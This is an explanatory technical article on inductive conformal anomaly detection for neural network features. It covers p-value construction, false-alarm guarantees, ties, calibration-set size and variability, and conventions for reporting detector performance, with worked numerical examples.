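# Inductive Conformal Anomaly Detection on Neural Network Features: Non-Conformity Measures, Calibration Sets and Test Power

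## What is the test for, and what must a reader know first?

Inductive conformal anomaly detection is a statistical test of whether a new input resembles a set of normal data. It scores how strange the input is, compares that score with the scores of held-out normal inputs, and raises an alarm when few of them score as high. The user sets a limit on the false alarm rate beforehand. The method stays within that limit on average, whatever the data's distribution, provided that the new normal input and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Researchers apply the method to neural networks because a network's output is often a poor indication that an input is unlike its training data.

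An image classifier can confidently label a picture that belongs to none of its classes. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, learns to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, which include neither verdigris, the green crust on old copper, nor the photosphere, the visible surface of the sun. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 pictures of such foreign things that a ResNet-50 assigns to ImageNet classes with high confidence. They removed the 1,000 familiar classes from a larger image collection, kept the pictures that the ResNet-50 labelled confidently, and then chose clear ones by hand. Because the pictures were selected for this failure, ImageNet-O doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on foreign pictures in general. However, the same pictures also fooled networks of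 other designs that had played no part in the selection, so the weakness is not unique to ResNet-50.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the normal data. Training a more accurate classifier does not reliably make OOD inputs easier to detect. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Averaged over 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets, detection improved as classifier accuracy rose to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original training recipe, and declined slightly at higher accuracies.

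### What a detector can read inside a network

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each taking numbers from the previous layer and producing new ones. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, a layer contains many channels, each of which applies one learned filter across the image. This produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with large values where the filter responds strongly. Taking the maximum or average of each map gives one number per channel, and these numbers form the layer's feature vector. The last feature vector before the output is called the penultimate one and is usually written φ(x) for an input x.

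The network computes one number per class, the logit, from φ(x) through a linear map z = Wφ(x) + b. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive shares that sum to 1, by dividing exp(z) for each class by the total over all classes. The largest share is the maximum softmax probability, which is what most people mean by a classifier's confidence. The exponential magnifies small differences between logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a share of 67%, and raising its logit to 4 brings the share to 94%. The shares cover only the classes the network was trained on, so softmax cannot assign any share to "none of these".

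Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. A randomly chosen real digit still had higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Confidence is therefore fairly useful for ranking inputs even though it is misleading as a probability, and a conformal test needs only the ranking.

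The features are still worth examining, because the confidence does not reflect much of the information in them. Shin and Kim (2026) calculate how much is lost in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. A small change δ in the feature vector φ(x) changes the confidence by roughly g·δ, where g is the gradient of the confidence with respect to the features, so a change at right angles to g leaves the confidence unchanged to first order. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer whose penultimate vector has 768 entries, there are 767 independent directions in which a small change in the features barely affects the confidence. This loss occurs even where the logits preserve the whole feature vector, because the confidence reduces all the logits to one number.

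The argument is local, since g differs from input to input, and it shows only that the ignored directions could contain extra information. Whether they contain anything useful depends on the task and has to be tested by experiment. Shin and Kim report that feature-based detectors designed for OOD inputs do worse than plain confidence at detecting ordinary images that a classifier gets wrong.

The evidence for using features is stronger for OOD inputs. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on house numbers from the SVHN collection. With thresholds set to flag 5% of normal images, confidence detected 32.47% of the house numbers, while a distance computed from the penultimate features detected 54.51%. The paper also found that earlier layers,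 which retain more detail of the input, often separated OOD images from normal ones better than the last layer did, which is why some detectors use many layers at once.

### The hypothesis test

The usual statistical way to turn a score into a decision is a hypothesis test. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) sets out such a test for neural networks. The null hypothesis is that the input is normal, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the normal data. A non-conformity measure s gives each input x a non-conformity score s(x), which is larger when x looks stranger. The p-value is the probability that a normal input would score at least as high as x. The detector flags x if the p-value is at most a chosen alarm level ε.

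An anomaly test can flag a normal input (a type I error) or miss an anomaly. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a normal input. Power is the probability that it flags an anomalous input at a fixed alarm level, so a test that misses 30% of anomalies has a power of 70%.

A small p-value does not give the probability that the input is an anomaly. Suppose one input in a thousand is anomalous, ε is 0.01 and power is 80%. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector catches 80 of the 100 anomalies but also flags about 999 normal inputs, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct.

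"Normal" can have more than one meaning for a classifier with many classes. Haroush and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that an image belongs to any of the training classes from the narrower one that it belongs to the class the network predicted. Rejecting the narrower hypothesis may mean that the image is OOD, or that the network misclassified an ordinary image. A user who wants to stop wrong answers of every kind may prefer that test, but one who wants to find only OOD inputs will count some of its alarms as mistakes.

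Computing a p-value exactly requires the distribution of scores among normal inputs, which nobody knows for network features. The conformal method instead holds back a calibration set of n normal inputs that had no part in building s. It counts how many of them score at least as high as x, adds one, and divides the result by n + 1. With 999 calibration inputs, nine of which score at least as high as x, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

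The resulting guarantee covers only false alarms. A non-conformity measure that returned random numbers would satisfy it, but would flag anomalies at the same low rate as normal inputs. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, note that the proof of validity does not depend on how well s separates anomalies from normal inputs, but the test's power does. The only justification for better features or more layers is therefore that they help catch more anomalies.

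### What a hand-set threshold lacks

Most anomaly detectors produce a score and leave the cut-off to the user, who may choose it by eye or by trying it on whatever anomalies are at hand. These detectors do not supply the distribution of scores on normal inputs or a threshold that limits false positives (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*), so the user learns the false-alarm rate after deployment.

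*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) measures the errors this can cause. The paper tests ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN, a detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image before reading the confidence. When the threshold was tuned on a sample of OOD images from CIFAR-100, which look similar to those in CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 19.56% of normal images. It missed 17% of house numbers and under 2% of the images in each of two other OOD sets.

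They also placed the threshold where it flagged 5% of normal images. The miss rate rose to 4.30% on one OOD set (a reduced version of ImageNet), 11.40% on another (pictures of scenes) and 50.92% on the house numbers. The false-alarm rate was the same in all three cases because it depends only on the normal data. The miss rate depends on which anomalies turn up, and a user can rarely know that in advance. This is a good reason to attach the guarantee to false alarms, but it leaves the miss rate without any guaranteed limit.

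A cut-off at the 95th percentile of normal scores is close to a conformal test. The conformal version adds a small correction for the finite number of calibration inputs and a proof that the false-alarm rate holds for new inputs. It also explicitly requires that the threshold be set on data not used to build the score, a requirement that is easy to violate.

### From conformal prediction to anomaly detection

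The method comes from conformal prediction, which turns a model's prediction into a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) dates the beginnings of conformal prediction to 1996–1999 and credits Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published the first paper, *Learning by Transduction*, in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer presented the theory in a book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005.

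The original procedure was slow because each new input required recomputing the scores of all the old data. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the need for this recomputation in 2002, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), by splitting the data once. They used one part, the proper training set, to build the score and the other to calibrate it. The terms "inductive conformal prediction" and "split conformal prediction" both refer to this version.

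Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman adapted conformal prediction from predicting labels to raising alarms in surveillance. Their 2011 paper, *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, proposed a detector that compares a moving object's path with its nearest neighbours among earlier paths. Their general procedure, the Conformal Anomaly Detector, retained the heavy computation of the original method. As Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) explain in *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams*, the detector must evaluate the non-conformity measure t times at the t-th observation, each time against a different reference sample. The 10,000th observation therefore requires 10,000 evaluations, which is impractical if each one involves refitting a model of network features.

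*Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) introduced the inductive form. This method keeps the proper training set fixed, so the user can compute the calibration scores once and store them, and each new input needs only one evaluation. Its only design parameter is the non-conformity measure. On a set of vessel trajectories, the observed alarm rate agreed with the chosen one. The trajectories had no anomaly labels, so the experiment could confirm the calibration but not measure power.

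Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman applied conformal prediction to neural networks in 2007. Haroush and colleagues later extended the inductive method from a network's last layer to all of its layers and used it to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

### How papers measure detectors

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots power against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. It is convenient for comparing scores because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it gives little information about performance at any particular false-alarm rate.

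The area is also the average power over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and few users would tolerate most of that range. Rates up to 5% make up only a twentieth of it, so a detector could catch nothing at 5% false alarms and still reach an AUROC of 95%. Real detectors differ less than that, but two with nearly the same AUROC can still differ in power at 5% false alarms. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, plain softmax confidence had an AUROC of 89.88% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. ODIN had 89.90% for the same pair of datasets in the test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, on a different network. At 5% false alarms, softmax confidence caught 32% of the house numbers and ODIN caught 49%.

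The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the more useful figure for a test with a fixed alarm level, since it estimates power at ε = 0.05. It is only an estimate because benchmarks usually set the threshold on the same normal test images used for evaluation, whereas a conformal test must set it beforehand on separate normal images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that the AUROC ignores the width of the gap between normal and anomalous scores. This width matters a great deal when someone sets the threshold by hand, because a narrow gap is easy to miss. It matters less in a conformal test, where the p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged.

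Papers differ on which class they call "positive". If normal inputs are positive, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of anomalies that it misses. If anomalies are positive, the TPR is the power and the FPR is the false-alarm rate. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats anomalies as positive and the ODIN paper treats normal inputs as positive, but both report an FPR at 95% TPR. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) found that papers on outlier detection cite one another while switching between the two definitions without explanation.

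| Source | Positive class | Reported figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | normal | TNR (true negative rate) at 95% TPR | share of OOD inputs caught at 5% false alarms |
| *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* | normal | FPR at 95% TPR | share of OOD inputs missed at 5% false alarms |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, on Outlier Exposure | OOD | FPR95 | false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs |
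| Haroush and colleagues | OOD | TPR95 | share of OOD inputs caught at 5% false alarms |

Subtracting the ODIN paper's figure from 100% gives the detection rate at 5% false alarms. This conversion does not work for the Outlier Exposure figure, which describes a different point on the curve. That paper's baseline for CIFAR-10 has an FPR95 of 34.9%, meaning that catching 95% of anomalies also causes alarms on about a third of normal inputs. A reader who applied the ODIN definition would conclude, without justification, that the detector catches 65.1% of anomalies at 5% false alarms.

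From here on, "false-alarm rate" means the fraction of normal inputs that a detector flags, and "power" or "detection rate" means the fraction of anomalies that it flags, even where the original papers use other names.

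## How does a score become a p-value with a bounded false-alarm rate?

The inductive detector works as follows:

1. Divide the normal data at random into a proper training set and a calibration set of n inputs.
2. Build the non-conformity measure s from the proper training set alone. A simple choice for network features is to average the feature vectors of the training images and let s(x) be the distance from φ(x) to that average.
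3. Compute the calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ and store them in sorted order.
4. For a new input x, compute s(x) and the p-value p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores with Sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).
5. Flag x if p(x) ≤ ε.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the method to simulated self-driving cars. They suggest using the network's own training data as the proper training set and collecting more data for calibration after training. The Python package by Hennhöfer and colleagues also lets users calibrate an already fitted model on normal inputs that were not used to train it.

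The last two steps are equivalent to applying a threshold to the score. Let k be ε(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number. The p-value is at most ε exactly when fewer than k calibration scores equal or exceed s(x), so s(x) must be above the k-th largest calibration score. With 999 calibration inputs and ε = 0.05, k is 50, so the detector flags every input that scores above the 50th largest calibration score.

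### Why the bound holds

Suppose the new input is normal and exchangeable with the n calibration inputs. The measure s was fixed before anyone looked at these n + 1 inputs, so the same function scores all of them. Reordering the inputs therefore only reorders the scores, which means the scores are exchangeable too.

We assume for now that no two scores are equal. If we know the n + 1 score values but not which input each one belongs to, exchangeability makes all (n + 1)! ways of assigning the values to the inputs equally likely. The new input's score has any given rank in n! of these assignments, so each rank has probability n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1).

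If the new score is the r-th largest, then r − 1 calibration scores exceed it and the p-value is r/(n + 1). The p-value of a normal input is therefore equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. If k of these values are at most ε, the false-alarm rate is k/(n + 1), which cannot exceed ε.

The argument holds for any score distribution, number of features or network accuracy. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* presents it as a case of the permutation test, which E. J. G. Pitman formalised in 1937. A permutation test compares a quantity computed on the data in their actual order with the same quantity computed under every reordering. Here the quantity is the rank of the last item.

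Exchangeable inputs need not be independent. Suppose we shuffle an archive of 10,000 normal images, then use the first 1,000 for calibration and the next one as the test input. The draws are dependent because no image can be drawn twice, but every order is equally likely, so the proof still holds. However, exchangeable inputs must all have the same distribution, so an OOD input violates the assumption, and the test is designed to detect that violation.

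Rounding can make the test stricter than the user intended. With 39 calibration inputs and ε = 0.05, k is 2 and the false-alarm rate is 2/40, exactly 5%. With 38, k falls to 1 and the rate falls to 1/39, or 2.6%, so the test is also less likely to catch an anomaly. A user can avoid this by choosing n so that ε(n + 1) is a whole number. Each rate is an average over possible calibration sets and new inputs, so a particular calibration set may give a detector with a higher rate.

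### An example with 19 calibration scores

Suppose the measure is a distance and the 19 calibration scores are 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.7, 4.1, 4.6 and 5.2. A new input with a score of 2.4 has ten calibration scores above it and a p-value of 11/20, or 0.55. For a score of 4.3, only 4.6 and 5.2 are larger, so the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. A score of 5.9 exceeds all 19 and gives 1/20, or 0.05.

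A score of 590 also gives a p-value of 0.05. This is the smallest possible p-value here, because the formula counts the new input itself even when its score exceeds every calibration score. At ε = 0.01 this detector will therefore never raise an alarm, so its false-alarm rate stays within the bound but its power is zero.

Some papers flag an input when its p-value is at most ε, and others when it is below ε. The difference matters at ε = 0.05. The table gives the false-alarm rate of each rule for 19 calibration scores without ties.

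| Alarm level ε | Flag if p ≤ ε | Flag if p < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no alarm possible (0%) | no alarm possible (0%) |
| 0.05 | score exceeds all 19 (5%) | no alarm possible (0%) |
| 0.10 | score exceeds at least 18 (10%) | score exceeds all 19 (5%) |

Both rules are valid, but "at most" gives more power without weakening the guarantee. They differ only when ε(n + 1) is a whole number. With 20 calibration scores, the smallest p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so either rule can raise an alarm at 0.05.

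The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm is possible only if n is at least 1/ε − 1, which is 99 calibration inputs for ε = 0.01 and 999 for ε = 0.001. Hennhöfer and colleagues' package can also produce smaller p-values by fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores and reading the p-value from the curve. A score of 590 would then get a far smaller p-value than a score of 5.9. However, this method loses the guarantee on the false-alarm rate, because the p-value now depends on how well the curve describes scores more extreme than any in the calibration set.

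### Why the formula adds one

Adding one to the top and bottom of the fraction of calibration scores that reach s(x) prevents excess false alarms. A normal new input has the largest of the n + 1 scores with probability 1/(n + 1), assuming no ties. Without the added ones, the fraction is then zero, and the detector raises an alarm at every ε, however small. With 19 calibration scores, this happens to 5% of normal inputs, so a user who asked for a false-alarm rate of 1% would get 5%.

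Cai and Koutsoukos define the p-value as the fraction of the n calibration scores that are at least as high as the input's score, without adding one to the numerator and denominator. They flag an input when its p-value is below ε. The false-alarm rate is then εn, rounded up to a whole number, divided by n + 1. This can exceed ε, but by less than 1/(n + 1), so the omission is harmless when n is large compared with 1/ε. With 2,000 calibration scores and ε = 0.05, the rate is 100/2,001, just under 5%. A p-value of zero is more of a problem when a detector combines many p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos track a sequence of inputs by multiplying together negative powers of the p-values, so a single zero would make the product infinite.

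The same omission was once common in permutation tests. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, statisticians in the late twentieth century often computed p-values from a random sample of reorderings and treated the plain fraction as an estimate of the exact p-value. Belinda Phipson and Gordon Smyth pointed out in 2010 that this can produce far too many false positives in small samples, and that adding one fixes this.

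The direction of the inequality in a p-value formula depends on whether stranger inputs get smaller or larger scores. Bates and colleagues use scores that are smaller for stranger inputs, so they count the calibration scores that are at most s(x). Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, print the same inequality for scores that are larger for stranger inputs. As printed, their formula would give the strangest inputs the largest p-values, although an identity later in the paper has the right direction.

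### Ties

The guarantee still holds when scores are tied. If ties were broken at random, the new input would be equally likely to hold each rank, and the bound would follow as before. The formula instead counts every calibration score tied with s(x) as larger, so its p-value is never smaller than the one from random tie-breaking, and it flags normal inputs no more often.

Ties can greatly reduce the test's power, though. For example, a measure might count how many of a network's five chosen layers look unusual, so its scores are whole numbers from 0 to 5. If 60 of 999 calibration inputs score 5, a new input that also scores 5 has a p-value of 61/1,000, or 0.061, and the detector does not flag it at ε = 0.05. Since 5 is the highest possible score, the detector never flags anything, even if every anomaly scores 5.

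Laxhammar and Falkman avoid this loss by randomising. Their algorithm in Laxhammar and Falkman's *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012) draws a random number τ between 0 and 1 and computes

p(x) = (number of scores larger than s(x) + τ × number of scores equal to s(x)) / (n + 1),

where the second count includes the new input itself. For a normal input this p-value is uniform over the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the false-alarm rate is exactly ε for every ε and every n. It also makes no difference whether the rule says "below" or "at most". In the example with five layers, an input that scores 5 now has a p-value of 0.061τ, and the detector flags it with probability 50/61, or 82%.

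Randomisation also removes the 1/(n + 1) floor, but this benefit is smaller. With 19 calibration scores, an input that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of τ/20. At ε = 0.01 the detector flags it only if τ is at most 0.2, which happens one time in five. The false-alarm rate is 1/20 × 1/5, exactly 1%, but the detector still misses an anomaly that always scores higher than all 19 four times out of five. The outcome also depends on a random number unrelated to the input, so two runs on the same image can disagree. An engineer who has to explain why the system did not flag a particular image may reasonably prefer a larger calibration set.

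*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) mentions a milder remedy, adding a little random noise to the scores. Both the calibration scores and the new score have to receive noise, and it should be smaller than the gaps between distinct scores so that only ties change order. This leaves the floor in place. With no ties and a large n, the false-alarm rate is close to ε.

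### Why the measure must not have seen the calibration data

The rank argument fails if s was fitted to the calibration inputs but not to the new one. For example, let s(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image in a reference collection that includes the calibration images. Every calibration image is then its own nearest neighbour and has a score of zero. A new normal image that isn't an exact copy of a stored one has a positive score, which is higher than every calibration score, so its p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration images, this p-value is 0.001, so a detector with ε = 0.05 flags every such image.

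Most overlap between the training and calibration sets has a smaller effect than that, but usually in the same direction. A network tends to fit its training images more closely than new ones. Calibration scores computed on those training images are therefore too low, and new normal images look anomalous by comparison.

The proof assumes nothing about the proper training set, which may come from a different distribution or contain anomalies. The false-alarm bound holds as long as the calibration inputs and the new normal input are exchangeable with each other. This matters for neural networks because users often take a network that someone else trained on unknown data. A poor proper training set reduces power but does not affect validity.

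Training can even use the calibration data, provided that it uses the new inputs in the same way. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, describe one such method, AdaDetect, which pools the calibration inputs with the new inputs and trains a classifier to distinguish the pool from the remaining normal data. The training algorithm receives no labels showing which members of the pool are new, so it cannot favour the calibration inputs, and the scores within the pool remain exchangeable. If the new inputs include anomalies, the classifier can also learn what distinguishes them.

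### The full detector and what splitting costs

The older, full conformal detector (also called transductive) applies this principle to all the data. It adds the new input to the N normal ones, removes each of the N + 1 inputs in turn, builds the measure from the other N, and scores the input left out. It then ranks the new input's score among all N + 1. Because it treats every input the same way, the rank argument applies without splitting the data.

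With 1,000 normal inputs, the full detector needs 1,001 versions of the measure for each new input, while the inductive detector uses one version for all of them. Ishimtsev and colleagues point out that the inductive detector is formally a special case of the full one, in which the measure ignores the reference data it is given and always uses the fixed proper training set. The inductive detector's guarantee therefore follows from the full detector's.

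For network features, the amount of extra computation depends on what has to be rebuilt. If the network stays fixed and only an average feature vector changes, each version takes very little time. Keeping the network fixed is valid only if it was not trained on any of the N normal inputs. Otherwise the network is part of the measure and has to be retrained for every version.

Splitting has three drawbacks, according to Lee, Popov and Ren. It leaves less data for building the measure. It also makes the p-values coarser. With 1,000 normal inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001 in the full method but 1/501 if half of the inputs go to calibration. The third drawback is that the results depend on how the data were divided. *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023) illustrates this by analysing the same two-dimensional data 100 times with different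 random splits and plotting how often each point was reported as an outlier. An unscrupulous analyst could try many splits and report the most convenient one. To address this problem, the paper averages the evidence over many splits, but Lee, Popov and Ren note that averaging weakens the signal from all but the most extreme outliers.

The loss of power from splitting depends mainly on the amount of normal data. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) cites work from 2018 that found split and full conformal prediction often gave very similar intervals, and recommended splitting because it is faster. That work compared methods for predicting numbers, not detecting anomalies. Lee, Popov and Ren report higher power for their full methods than for existing ones on simulated data and on a collection of ordinary and malicious prompts for language models. They expect the advantage to be greatest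 when normal examples are scarce. An image classifier usually has tens of thousands of normal images, so setting aside a few thousand probably reduces power only slightly. Someone with 200 labelled prompts has more reason to avoid splitting.

Other methods compromise between these two. The version by Lee, Popov and Ren that takes the least computation fits a single measure once to the normal data and a batch of new inputs together, without distinguishing between them, and uses it to score everything. However, anomalies in the batch can influence the measure so that they look more normal. Leaving each input out of the fit used to score it prevents this, but requires a separate fit for every normal and new input.

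*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) instead borrows from cross-validation. With ten folds, for example, the user builds ten measures, each from nine-tenths of the normal data, and uses each one to score the remaining tenth. Every normal input then contributes to both training and calibration. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that these variants lack the split method's exact guarantee. The guarantee does not carry over because calibration scores and new scores are not fully interchangeable. A calibration score comes from one measure that has not seen that input, while a new input's score comes from a combination of measures.

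### What an alarm means

Cai and Koutsoukos list three possible explanations for an alarm: the input is rare but normal, the input is OOD, or the data violate the assumption behind the test. A single p-value cannot distinguish between them. Alarms on rare normal inputs are unavoidable, and ε is the rate of such alarms that the user has agreed to accept.

Particle physics provides an example of a violated assumption. Physicists search for new particles by looking for unusual collisions within a chosen range of masses, the signal region, and use the neighbouring ranges, the sidebands, as normal data. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) calibrated a detector on the sidebands of the LHC Olympics data, a public benchmark of simulated collisions. Because the simulation records which collisions are ordinary background, the paper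 could separately examine the p-values of background collisions in the signal region. These should have been uniform but visibly were not, because background collisions had different scores in the two regions. The actual false-alarm rate therefore no longer matched the chosen alarm level. The paper corrected the p-values by estimating how the score distributions differed and reweighting the calibration scores.

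The same check works for a neural network if the user can collect inputs known to be normal from where the detector will run. At ε = 0.05, the detector should flag about one in twenty of them. If it flags one in five of a large sample, the calibration data probably do not match the conditions of use.

A p-value of 0.002 means that 0.002 is the lowest alarm level at which the detector would have flagged the input. It is easy to mistake for a probability about that particular input. Laxhammar and Falkman write that the p-value corresponds to the probability of classifying the input as anomalous when it is not, but that probability is a property of the alarm rule and is at most ε, whatever the input's p-value.

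The probability that a flagged input really is an anomaly depends on how common anomalies are, which is why only 7% of the alarms were correct in the earlier example. If a share π of inputs is anomalous, the power is β and the false-alarm rate is α, then Bayes' rule gives

P(anomaly | alarm) = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With the same power and false-alarm rate as in that example, the probability rises to 90% when one input in ten is anomalous. The conformal test does not give β or π, and π may be unknown or change from week to week.

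A large p-value means only that the input does not look unusual by the measure s, so the input could still be anomalous. If s compares average brightness, an OOD image of ordinary brightness will not have a small p-value, however many calibration images there are.

### Why calibration cannot improve the ranking

Novello and colleagues make the relation between p-values and ordinary detection scores explicit. Let F(x) be the fraction of calibration scores that are at least s(x). This is the false-alarm rate, as measured on the calibration set, of a detector whose threshold sits exactly at s(x). The p-value is then

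p(x) = (n·F(x) + 1) / (n + 1).

As s(x) rises, F(x) and the p-value fall or stay the same. Calibrating a single score therefore cannot correct the ranking when a normal input scores higher than an anomaly.

However, calibration can give different scores the same p-value. With the 19 scores above, inputs scoring 5.5 and 6.0 both have a p-value of 0.05. The AUROC counts a tie between an anomaly and a normal input as half correct, so it drops slightly if the anomaly had the higher score and rises slightly if the normal input did. Such a rise reflects lost information rather than better detection. With thousands of calibration scores, few pairs are tied and the AUROC hardly changes.

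Novello and colleagues also report a "conformal AUROC", a cautious estimate of a detector's performance. They replace each measured false-alarm rate on the ROC curve with an upper bound, chosen so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with 99% confidence. This makes the conformal AUROC lower than the usual one, although the detector itself is unchanged. In their test of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using OOD images that resemble the training data, the AUROC fell from 87.68% to 86.56% for plain softmax confidence and from 90.70% to 89.69% for nearest-neighbour distance in feature space. The corrections are similar in size, so the nearest-neighbour score remains higher.

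Power at a fixed alarm level is the probability that an anomaly scores above the k-th largest calibration score. Calibration sets this threshold, and the share of anomalies above it depends on the non-conformity measure. Conformal calibration would give softmax confidence and the feature distance from the 2018 experiment with house numbers the same bound on false alarms, but most of the difference in their detection rates would remain.

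These limits apply to calibrating one score with one calibration set. A detector that computes a p-value for each of several layers and combines them can rank inputs differently from any single layer, and its power may be higher or lower.

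## What must the calibration set be like?

The bound ε on the false-alarm rate holds on average over the calibration sets a user might draw, but a working detector uses only one. If that set contains too few of the more unusual normal inputs, the threshold is too low, and the detector raises too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. A larger set makes this less likely, but it does not help if the calibration inputs differ systematically from the normal inputs the detector receives later.

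### How much the false-alarm rate varies

Suppose the calibration inputs are independent and no scores are tied. As before, let k be ε(n + 1), rounded down (many papers write ℓ), so the detector flags every input that scores above the k-th largest calibration score. Each calibration score has a tail probability, which is the probability that a new normal input scores higher. Whatever the distribution of the scores, these n tail probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The detector's false-alarm rate is the k-th smallest of them, so it has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean m = k/(n + 1) and standard deviation √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)).

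With 100 calibration inputs and ε = 0.1, k is 10. The false-alarm rate has a mean of 9.9% and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, and about one calibration set in 18 gives a detector that flags more than 15% of normal inputs. With 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.05, k is 50 and the standard deviation is 0.7 points. A rate of 6% could then plausibly be due to chance, but a rate of 8% would suggest another cause.

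| Calibration inputs | ε | Mean false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.9% | 3.0 points | 5.5% to 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.3 points | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.1 points | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The standard deviation, as a fraction of ε, is roughly 1/√(nε), so low alarm levels need much more data. Keeping the standard deviation to a tenth of ε takes about 100/ε calibration inputs, or 10,000 at ε = 0.01.

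Novello and colleagues checked the Beta law on real images. The SVHN collection of house numbers includes about 530,000 extra pictures, which they divided into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they estimated the false-alarm rate at ε = 0.1 on the remaining pictures. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had parameters close to those predicted.

The law requires independent inputs, but the average guarantee requires only exchangeable ones. A thousand frames from a few videos may therefore give a much more variable detector than a thousand unrelated photographs.

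### A guarantee for the set in hand

The average guarantee is called marginal validity. With 1,000 calibration inputs and ε = 0.05, about 48% of calibration sets still give a false-alarm rate above 5%, though usually only slightly above. Bates and colleagues point out that this may not satisfy a company that buys one expensive dataset and builds one detector from it. They propose calibration-conditional validity, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most ε for every ε at once, where δ is chosen in advance.

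Their method corrects the p-values after the usual calculation. It uses a list of increasing limits b₁, …, bₙ, chosen so that when n uniform random numbers are sorted, with probability at least 1 − δ the smallest is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on through the whole list. The user then replaces each p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ and leaves a p-value of 1 unchanged.

This works because an input gets a p-value of i/(n + 1) or less only if it scores above the i-th largest calibration score, and a normal input does so with probability equal to the i-th smallest tail probability. Unless the calibration set is one of the unlucky ones, this probability is at most bᵢ, which is what a valid p-value requires.

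Many lists satisfy the condition, and they differ in how much they raise the small p-values that lead to alarms. The DKWM version, which uses an inequality of Dvoretzky, Kiefer, Wolfowitz and Massart, adds the same amount everywhere:

bᵢ = i/n + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

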